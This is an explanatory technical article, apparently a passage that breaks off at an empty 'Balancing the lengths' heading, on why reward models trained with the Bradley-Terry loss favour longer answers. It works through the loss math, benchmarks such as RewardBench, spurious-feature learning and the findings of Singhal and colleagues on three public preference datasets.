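# Length bias in reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss

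## Reward models, preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which should be higher for better answers. Chatbot developers rely on these scores because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reward models commonly have a length bias, meaning that they tend to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants. This bias comes partly from how developers fit the scores to people's comparisons.

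### From comparisons to a trained model

The procedure became standard with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it with about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3, and then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields 6 preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

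The team built the reward model from the fine-tuned language model by removing the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and having the model output a single number instead. They trained this reward model on the preference pairs from about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used the number as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusted the language model until its answers scored well. The policy is the language model that developers train or select to obtain high reward.

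The labels in such data are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. With labels this uncertain, any property of an answer that predicts the choice somewhat better than chance improves the fit, even if it has little to do with quality.

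Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists AI feedback and automatic task checkers, as well as people, as sources of comparisons. The paper *RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into discriminative ones, which output a scalar, and generative ones, which produce their verdict as text. Many generative models write a critique or a list of criteria first, but this does not necessarily remove length bias. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, point out that if training rewards only the final verdict, a generative model can still pick the winner by length or style and then produce criteria to match. The scalar models are the relevant ones here because developers usually train them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

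### The probability and the loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and its classic use is ranking sports teams from the results of their matches. Each team has a strength, and the probability that one team beats another depends on the difference between the two strengths. In reward modelling the answers are the teams and the annotator's choice is the result of the match. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the chosen answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The model's probability that an annotator picks $y^+$ is then

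$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, $\Delta$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big].$$

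The table gives a few example values. The last column is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$.

| Reward gap | Probability of the chosen answer | Loss on the pair | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, on every pair. Increasing the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one from 0 to 1 point lowers the loss by 0.38, and increasing it from 1 to 3 lowers it by only about 0.26 more. If the rejected answer scores one point higher, the loss is 1.313. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap in favor of the chosen answer always lowers it a little further, whatever the source of the gap.

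In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions about annotators under which the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Each answer has a fixed true utility for its prompt. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability of picking an answer is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. A Gaussian distribution gives a closely related model, Thurstone's of 1927. The logistic distribution is centred on zero, which matters for length because biases particular to one annotator can average out, but a preference for long answers that most annotators share does not. A reward model fitted to their choices will treat that preference as part of the utility.

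Sun and colleagues also explain why answers differ from sports teams in practice. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of anonymous chatbots, 130 chatbots had played more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 each, which is ample for estimating a separate strength for every chatbot. In typical preference data, each answer appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must later score answers that appeared in none, so it has to compute the score from features of the text. In the simplest version, which dates from 1973, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. A neural network learns its own features, but training still gives weight to features that differ between chosen and rejected answers in a consistent direction, and length is one of the easiest features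 to extract from a text.

### What cancels and what stays

Suppose the score is a sum of three terms:

$$r(x,y) = a(x,y) + b(x) + c(y).$$

The term $a$ depends on the prompt and the answer together, $b$ on the prompt alone and $c$ on the answer alone. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the gap is

$$\Delta = \big[a(x,y^+) - a(x,y^-)\big] + \big[c(y^+) - c(y^-)\big].$$

The prompt-only term $b(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. A reward model could add five points to the score of every answer to a question about cooking without changing the probabilities or the loss. Zhao proves this with the same subtraction and concludes that a raw score has no absolute meaning. An answer to a medical question that scores 7 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 2. Because a constant shift doesn't affect the loss, Ouyang and colleagues could shift all their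 rewards so that the example answers written by their contractors had an average score of zero.

The answer-only term $c(y)$ remains in the reward gap. If $c(y)$ grows with length and the chosen answer is longer, it widens the gap and lowers the loss, even where $a$ contributes nothing.

The same asymmetry carries over to the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal policy. The setting is reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy before training. The best policy under that penalty is

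$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

A reward term $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt multiplies the probability of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. A term $c(y)$ that depends on the answer still affects the probabilities, because its factor, $e^{c(y)/\beta}$, differs between answers. If $c$ increases with length, long answers become more probable than the rest of the reward would make them, and a weaker KL penalty (a smaller $\beta$) makes the effect larger.

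Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on this contrast in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They write a reward as the sum of a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part, which changes with the prompt. The reward gap splits in the same way, and splitting it is more useful because the gap alone decides which answer wins and $b(x)$ has already cancelled out of it.

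The definitions do not determine $a$ and $c$ uniquely, because adding any function of the answer to $c$ and subtracting it from $a$ leaves the total score unchanged. The prompt-free part of a trained reward model is therefore defined only relative to a rule for dividing the total, and Mao and colleagues supply one from information theory. They also concede that a plain sum may not suit every reward model or dataset.

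Some prompt-free scoring is appropriate. A garbled answer full of spelling errors is poor for nearly any prompt, so a reward model should give it a low score largely regardless of the question. Length is a more doubtful case because the right length depends on the prompt. Four hundred words may be right for a request to explain the causes of a war and absurd for a request to name the capital of France, so a fixed bonus per word must be wrong for at least one of them.

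### Held-out benchmarks

Since raw scores have no absolute meaning, researchers check a reward model by its accuracy on a held-out benchmark, a test set of preference pairs from sources other than the training data. The most widely used is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). The reward model scores the two answers to each prompt separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher, regardless of the size of the gap. Random scoring gives an accuracy of 50%.

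| Section | Pairs | Typical chosen answer | Typical rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good reply to an open-ended request | A clearly weaker reply, often from a weaker chatbot |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A reply that follows the instruction | A polished reply that misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a dangerous request, or help with a harmless one that sounds dangerous | The reverse |
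| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a correct mathematical solution | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |

Chat Hard is the most relevant section for studying length and other features that don't depend on the prompt. In about half of its pairs (226 of 456), the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt, so it can look excellent and still answer the wrong question. Reward models that did almost perfectly on Chat often did much worse here. For example, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, one of the leading models in Lambert and colleagues' original comparison, scored 99.4% on Chat and 65.1% on Chat Hard. Given enough pairs, a score well below 50% in a section suggests that the reward model relies on some feature that tends to favor the rejected answers there.

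Overall RewardBench scores are not always comparable across papers, because Lambert and colleagues originally included a fifth section of older test sets at half weight, while later papers often average only the four sections in the table. A reward model can also have a high average and still be considerably swayed by presentation. In the comparison that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest RewardBench average, 93.8%, while their own generative model scored 87.2%. On RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to catch reward models that are swayed by style, the Skywork model scored 67.3% and the generative model 75.7%.

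*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a deliberately harder successor to the original RewardBench. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Its six domains include factual accuracy and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

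### Measuring the policy

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers that somebody else picked. To find out how a reward model affects a policy, researchers need a way to apply the reward model and a way to judge the results.

In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This changes which answers reach the user without any further training, so it is an easy way to see what a reward model selects for.

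Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 candidate answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected answers on other tests. The score predicted reinforcement learning results much more weakly. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some top scorers produced poor ones when they derived from a different base model than the policy.

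A common measure of the results is the win rate, the average probability that a judge (usually another language model) assigns to the policy's answer being better than a reference model's answer to the same prompt. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. To get this length-controlled win rate, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and set its length term to zero.

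The correction matters because the judge has a length bias of its own. Dubois and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 Turbo to answer the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark either concisely or in as much detail as possible. The raw win rate against the same model's ordinary answers was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones. After the length correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining ten points could be bias that the regression failed to remove, or detail that the concise answers lacked. The correction also raised the rank correlation between the benchmark's ranking of chatbots and the one based on human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

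## How a reward that only counts words lowers the loss

Take a reward model that ignores the prompt and looks only at which of the two answers is longer. It gives the longer answer an advantage of $w$ points, the same in every pair. If the chosen answer is the longer one in a share $p$ of the pairs, the reward gap is $+w$ in those pairs and $-w$ in the others, and the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -p\,\log\sigma(w) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-w).$$

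The slope of this curve is $-p\,(1-\sigma(w)) + (1-p)\,\sigma(w)$, which simplifies to $\sigma(w) - p$. The loss therefore falls as $w$ grows until $\sigma(w)$, the model's probability that the longer answer wins, equals the share of pairs in which it does win. The minimum lies at

$$w^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.8$ this gives $w^* = \ln 4 = 1.39$, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.500, even though the model uses neither the prompt nor the content of the answers. The 0.500 is a weighted average of 0.223 on pairs where the longer answer wins and 1.609 on pairs where the shorter one wins. Raising $w$ above 1.39 adds more loss on the pairs with shorter winners than it removes on the pairs with longer winners.

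| Share of longer winners | Best advantage for the longer answer | Lowest loss from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.611 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 |

When the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, counting words lowers the loss by only 0.02, about a tenth of the reduction at 80%. The same formula rewards shorter answers when they win more often. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines three image-and-text datasets in which the longer answer wins between 31.5% and 67.8% of the time. At 31.5%, the best advantage for the longer answer is −0.78, so the shorter answer gets the higher reward.

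The same optimum appears in work on ordinary classifiers. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial datasets in which a core feature determines the label and a simpler, spurious feature agrees with it in a fixed share of cases. They show that the best classifier restricted to the spurious feature uses this log-odds value. When the spurious feature was much simpler, their networks closely followed it before they began to learn the core feature.

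### The first training step

A fixed advantage is a simplification. Suppose instead that the reward is proportional to length, $r = w\,\ell(y)$, with $\ell$ in hundreds of words. Write $d = \ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)$ for the chosen answer's lead in length, which is negative if the chosen answer is shorter. The reward gap is $wd$, and the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dw} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(wd))\,d\,\big].$$

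If training starts at $w = 0$, then $\sigma(wd)$ is one half for every pair and the slope is $-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[d]$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the first step changes $w$ in proportion to the mean length difference between chosen and rejected answers.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives this for any number of features. It studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself instead of training a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward with $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of an answer and the reference model's. When that quantity is a weighted sum of features, any feature whose mean differs between chosen and rejected answers gets some weight in the first training step, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

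A dataset with equal numbers of longer and shorter winners is therefore not necessarily balanced. If half of the chosen answers are 200 words longer than their rivals and the other half are 50 words shorter, the length rule is right exactly half the time. But the mean difference is still +75 words, so the first step makes $w$ positive, and training on length alone would continue to about 0.86 points per hundred words. The loss there is 0.55, well below 0.693, because the reward model gives the longer answer a high probability of winning where the length difference is large (and the longer answer does win) and a probability closer to one half where the difference is small.

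The first training step can also favor short answers when most chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones. If 60% of the chosen answers are 50 words longer and 40% are 100 words shorter, the mean difference is −10 words, which produces a slight preference for short answers. Anyone checking a dataset for length imbalance therefore needs both the mean difference and the share of chosen answers that are longer.

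### What length leaves for other features

The rate at which the loss falls as a gap widens, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, also scales a pair's gradient for every other parameter in the model. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair. Once the longer answer has its advantage of 1.39, the model assigns 80% probability to the correct preference in pairs where the longer answer won, so their weight falls to 0.2. The model then learns anything else from these pairs, such as whether the answer addresses the question, at two fifths of the original speed. These pairs make up four fifths of the data. The remaining pairs, where the shorter answer won, have a weight of 0.8.

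The two groups now pull equally hard, since 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8 are both 0.16. A feature that separates good answers from bad ones equally well in both groups therefore receives a combined pull of 0.32, which is 64% of the 0.5 it received before. Qiu and colleagues prove more generally that once a network has fully learned the spurious feature, the gradient for the core feature is multiplied by $4p(1-p)$, which is 0.36 at 90% agreement. A feature that appears only in pairs with longer winners loses more of its pull than this average, while one that appears only in pairs with shorter winners is learned faster than before.

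This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). That paper analyzes a two-class problem in which every example of one class contains one feature and only some contain another. Both features identify the class perfectly, but the network learns the rarer one slowly because the common one uses up most of the gradient. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) argues that this is a leading cause of uneven feature learning in networks trained with cross-entropy losses, which include the Bradley-Terry loss.

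Starvation delays learning but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Given an unlimited supply of fresh examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature even when the spurious one agreed with it 99% of the time. Reward models are rarely trained for that long, and often for only one pass over the data.

In the same experiments, the spurious feature could persist even after the model had learned the core feature. It faded when the agreement was around 60% but remained when the agreement was high, even with regularization. The loss formula from Qiu and colleagues can be used to calculate how much should remain. Suppose quality decides every label and 80% of the winners are longer. If the model has learned nothing about quality, the length advantage that minimizes the loss is 1.39. It falls to 0.97 if the model gives the better answer a lead of 1 point for quality, and to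 0.73 if the lead is 3 points. Qiu and colleagues state that the length advantage goes to zero as the quality lead grows without limit, but minimizing their formula shows that it approaches 0.69, half the starting value, and that only length's share of the total gap goes to zero.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Length often predicts the winner because good answers tend to contain more, which makes them longer. Zhao illustrates preference data with a pair in which the chosen answer is cautious and cites uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat, which would have added words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a related finding by Mahmoud and colleagues from reinforcement learning with written grading criteria. Criteria that require something to be present made up 90.2% of the total weight, and longer answers to the same prompt were more likely to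 meet them. Criteria that require something to be absent showed no such correlation.

If the annotators care only about quality, why should the reward model give length any weight of its own? Moya and colleagues solve for the weights at which training settles, on the assumption that reward gaps stay small. With one feature for quality, one for length and $\beta = 1$, their solution reduces to

$$w_{\text{length}} \approx \frac{2\,\big(S_{qq}\,m_\ell - S_{q\ell}\,m_q\big)}{S_{qq}S_{\ell\ell} - S_{q\ell}^2}.$$

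The means $m_q$ and $m_\ell$ are the chosen answer's average lead in quality and length. $S_{qq}$ and $S_{\ell\ell}$ are the average squared differences between the two answers in quality and length. $S_{q\ell}$ is the average product of the two differences, which is large when the better answer tends to be longer.

The weight on length is zero if the chosen answers are longer by exactly as much as their lead in quality predicts. This holds to a first approximation when annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with quality alone as the reward, and the model measures quality exactly. For example, if $S_{qq} = S_{\ell\ell} = 1$, $S_{q\ell} = 0.5$, $m_q = 0.4$ and $m_\ell = 0.2$, the weight on quality is 0.8 and the weight on length is zero, even though the chosen answers are longer on average.

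If the model measures quality with random error unrelated to length or the label, the error inflates $S_{qq}$ and leaves the other four numbers unchanged. When $S_{qq}$ doubles to 2, the weight on quality falls to 0.34 and the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.23, even though nothing about the annotators has changed. When a model can measure a proof's length accurately but its correctness only poorly, it predicts the annotators' choices better by using both measurements.

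The resulting length bias is therefore hard to call a mistake on the training data, where longer answers are better on average. It becomes a mistake when a policy produces answers that are longer without being better. Moya and colleagues describe the result more generally: a spurious feature gets weight in two ways, through its own mean difference and through its correlation with the features that matter. They say that the weight is "generically" nonzero, which allows for the exact cancellation above. A finite network cannot realistically measure the quality of real text exactly.

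### One prompt for each pair of answers

A prompt-free reward ought to fail as soon as the same two answers appear under different prompts. Suppose one answer is the single word "Paris" and the other is a 400-word description of the city. Asked for the capital of France, an annotator picks the first; asked what Paris is like, the second. If both comparisons are in the training data, a reward model that ignores the prompt must assign the same gap $\Delta$ between the two answers each time. It is right once and wrong once, and its average loss is

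$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is never below 0.693. Only a model that reads the prompt can do better.

Ordinary preference data rarely contain such cases. Mao and colleagues point out that there are far more possible answers than any dataset can hold, so different samples typically contain different pairs of answers. Widening the reward gap within each pair then lowers the loss, even if the model ignores the prompts. Rankings like those used for InstructGPT put each answer into several pairs, but these pairs all share one prompt, so they don't help.

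A large enough model could memorize a separate score for every answer in the dataset and bring the training loss close to zero without using the prompts at all. Scoring answers by length is a simple approximation of these memorized scores. Low training loss is therefore not evidence that a reward model takes the prompt into account. A proof discussed later shows that it may not even be possible to tell from the data whether a feature like length causes the preference.

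*The Devil Is in the Details* reports a similar result for reward models that judge answers to questions about pictures. Versions given only the text still showed "unreasonably high performance", because the wording predicted enough of the labels to make the pictures largely unnecessary.

### In what sense this is overfitting

Mao and colleagues say that a reward model trained on length-skewed data can easily "overfit" to length. Overfitting usually means learning accidents of the training sample, so that the model does well on examples it has seen but worse on new ones from the same source. More data reduces the problem. A model that follows the length rule isn't overfitted in this sense, because its accuracy on new data depends entirely on how those data are skewed.

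| New data | Share of longer winners | Accuracy of the length rule | Loss at an advantage of 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same skew | 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.916 |
| Reversed skew | 20% | 20% | 1.332 |

A developer who sets aside part of the dataset for validation will measure 80% accuracy and see no sign that the model has overfitted to the way the data were collected. On balanced data, its loss is higher than the 0.693 of a model that scores all answers the same, because its predictions are confident but wrong half the time.

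More data of the same kind does not help. Moya and colleagues split the error on new data into a part caused by the finite sample, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part caused by the change in the correlations, which does not. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that both routes to spurious weight depend only on the distribution of the comparisons.

The first team also tested this by training a small neural network with DPO on artificial data and evaluating it on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Their LessWrong post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reports that accuracy on the reversed pairs stayed at around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, to choose the better of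 two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Lobby size, street number and similar details did not, but they correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's value in the training data. The trained model chose correctly 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. A model that used only the irrelevant details would have scored roughly 50% with the correlation removed and close to zero with it reversed, so this one had also learned a good deal from the relevant details.

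These are toy tasks with no length feature, and the correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than any correlation with length in real preference data. They still support the diagnosis, because changing the data's distribution helped where a larger sample had not. The change was to add ties, pairs of about equally good options that differ in the irrelevant details, with the winner picked at random. On a tie, any reward gap increases the expected loss. Accuracy on the hotel task rose to 83% without the correlation and to 87% with it reversed, and stayed at 92% in the original setting. In the word-counting example, adding ties until they make up 30% of the data would lower $p$ from 0.80 to 0.71 and the best length advantage from 1.39 to 0.90.

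### The distance between two answers' representations

A real reward model has no input labelled "length". Its score is a weighted sum of the thousands of numbers in the last layer's internal state, the representation $h$, plus a constant. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, work out what this implies for the gradient. For the weights in the sum, the gradient from a single pair has the size

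$$(1-\sigma(\Delta))\;\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert.$$

The size of the gradient for the final layer is the prediction error, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, multiplied by the distance between the two answers' representations. A pair that the model gets wrong should change it more, but the gradient can still be small if the representations are close together. Xie and colleagues show that the same product limits the size of the gradient for the rest of the network, provided that the representation varies smoothly with the parameters.

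A refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request lie far apart, so the pair has a strong effect on training, while two programs that differ only by one wrong variable name lie so close together that the pair has a weak effect even if the model ranks them the wrong way round. Xie and colleagues sorted pairs into groups with almost the same prediction error and found that the gradient increased with distance in every group. The Reasoning section of RewardBench had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Distance was also a good proxy for the part of the full gradient that does not depend on prediction error. The correlation was 0.93 for Gemma-2B, and for Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

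Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NormBT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mu}{\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert + \epsilon}\;\log\sigma(\Delta)\right].$$

The small $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ is a running average of the distance, which keeps the typical weight near 1 as the representations change during training. Without the running average, NormBT did worse than the ordinary loss. The fraction is held constant in the gradient, so the model cannot lower its loss by moving representations apart. Xie and colleagues trained the two models on 80,000 pairs from each of two collections, Unified-Feedback and Skywork, and compared their RewardBench accuracy under the ordinary loss and under NormBT.

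| Model and training data | Reasoning | Chat Hard | Average of four sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 → 80.7 | 40.4 → 39.8 | 72.3 → 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 → 76.9 | 49.9 → 49.8 | 75.2 → 77.0 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 77.5 → 80.7 | 73.4 → 73.5 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1 → 74.6 | 78.3 → 78.7 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

The improvement in Reasoning looks real, since repeating the comparison with five random seeds on half as much data also gave an average gain of about 5 points. The score barely changed on Chat Hard, where polished answers to the wrong question do the most damage. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, which tests susceptibility to style, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. In best-of-N sampling, NormBT selected answers that a larger reward model scored higher, but that model was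 trained on the whole Unified-Feedback collection and could share any length bias the collection produces.

Xie and colleagues mention length bias only when surveying other people's work, and they do not report whether the distance is larger between answers of very different lengths. It plausibly is, and the reward proportional to length illustrates the effect this would have. Its representation is just the word count, so the distance is the absolute length difference $|d|$. Dividing by $|d|$ makes the first step proportional to $p - \tfrac12$ instead of the mean length difference. The first step would then be zero in the example with equal numbers of longer and shorter winners, but if the longer answer won in 80% of pairs, it would still push the reward towards long answers.

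## Three public preference datasets and the reward models trained on them

In the worked examples so far, the longer answer won 80% of the comparisons. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public datasets in which the longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of the time, and all three models still had a strong length bias. Their base model, Llama-7B, is obsolete, so the exact figures are only of historical interest, but later work has kept using the same datasets and some of their methods for reducing the bias.

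### A small imbalance and a large correlation

The three datasets differ in how the preferred answer was determined. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons in which people judged two answers to an open-ended question. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs from conversations. A language model wrote both answers, and the one written from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" automatically counts as rejected. The average answer has 169 tokens (words or pieces of words) in WebGPT, 236 in Stack and 45 in RLCD.

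Singhal and colleagues measured length bias by sampling eight answers to each prompt, computing the correlation between length and reward within each set, and averaging the correlations over many prompts. The prompt-only term $b(x)$ doesn't affect these correlations because it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying the loss formula for a fixed length advantage to each dataset.

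| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the length rule | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Best fixed advantage for the longer answer | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Share of the starting loss it saves | 0.9% | 2.7% | 5.0% |

Savings of 1%, 3% and 5% look too small to produce correlations this large. The imbalances also don't match the order of the correlations, since WebGPT has the weakest imbalance and the strongest correlation.

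Part of the puzzle arises because a correlation measures the effect of length relative to everything else that changes the reward. A reward model that adds 0.01 points per word and has learned nothing else has a correlation of 1. On WebGPT, the reward model is right only 61.5% of the time, so it has not learned much else, and even a weak length effect can produce a high correlation.

A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that length differences and reward gaps follow a joint normal distribution, and that the reward model is well calibrated, so its gap already includes whatever length reveals about the winner. If the length rule is right in a share $p$ of the pairs and the reward model in a share $a$, the correlation between the two is approximately

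$$\rho \approx \frac{\sin\big(\pi(p-\tfrac12)\big)}{\sin\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)}.$$

This gives 1 when the reward model is no more accurate than the length rule, and 0 when the lengths are balanced. It gives 0.50 for WebGPT, 0.51 for Stack and 0.49 for RLCD. The imbalance could account for nearly all of the correlation on Stack, but it leaves about 0.2 unexplained on WebGPT and RLCD. That remainder is rough, because the normal distribution is a guess and the reward models scored new samples from a language model rather than pairs from the datasets.

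### Large differences and easy features

The length rule does not account for how much longer one answer is than the other. Suppose the longer answer wins 73% of the time in the quarter of WebGPT pairs with the largest length differences, and half the time in the rest. The length rule would be right in about 56% of all pairs. But a reward model that gave longer answers a higher reward only when the length difference was large would reduce the starting loss by 4.0% instead of 0.9%. A reward proportional to length does roughly this.

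Large length differences are a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence that annotators respond to them is mixed. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 almost always picked the longer of two answers when the difference was large enough, although the longer answers may also have been better. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of judgments in many languages, both people and language models favored the longer answer more as the difference grew, but the effect weakened beyond 100 words. One suggested reason is that very long answers contained gibberish because the models were weak in some of the languages. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. People chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, with no clear sign that they did so more often when the length difference was larger.

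Length might also get more weight than the data justify because a network can extract it so easily. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial datasets with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that predicted it less often, and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal in the input. With enough amplification, the networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and could even rely on it more than on the core feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and additional layers made it stronger.

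This would be consistent with a leftover correlation that the statistics of the data don't explain. However, Hermann and colleagues used synthetic data and images, so their result shows only that this can happen in deep networks. Testing whether it happens in reward models requires observing one during training.

### What the reward models were confident about

Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over its data and recorded the reward gap of every training pair after each pass except the first, which was noisy. They call a pair's average gap the model's confidence, so a large negative value means the model scored the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one.

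Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the models learned little about them even after five passes. Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that the accuracy of the length rule rose steadily with it. The longer answer had usually won in pairs the reward model confidently ranked correctly, and the shorter answer had usually won in pairs where it confidently scored the wrong answer higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

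They suggest that a small set of easy, length-skewed pairs has an outsized effect on training. The grouping alone cannot establish this, because any reward model that scored mostly by length would be confidently right where the longer answer won and confidently wrong where it lost, whatever the source of its length bias.

Retraining gives a better test. Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on the examples they describe as low-confidence, about half of each dataset. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Accuracy dropped by 10.5 points on Stack and by a little under 3 points on the other two. The small drop in correlation on WebGPT suggests that a few easy pairs were not the main source of the bias there.

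In a variant of this experiment, they removed the easiest examples from RLCD, and the distribution of confidence values became more like WebGPT's, with most pairs near zero. They conclude that a strong length bias is a "symptom" of reward models failing to learn clear features from most of the data. This agrees with the rough calculation above, in which the same length effect produces a higher correlation when the model has learned less of anything else. It also suggests that better labels could weaken the bias even if the response lengths stay the same.

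When Singhal and colleagues replaced Llama-7B with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy improved only slightly, and the reward models still learned little.

### Balancing the lengths

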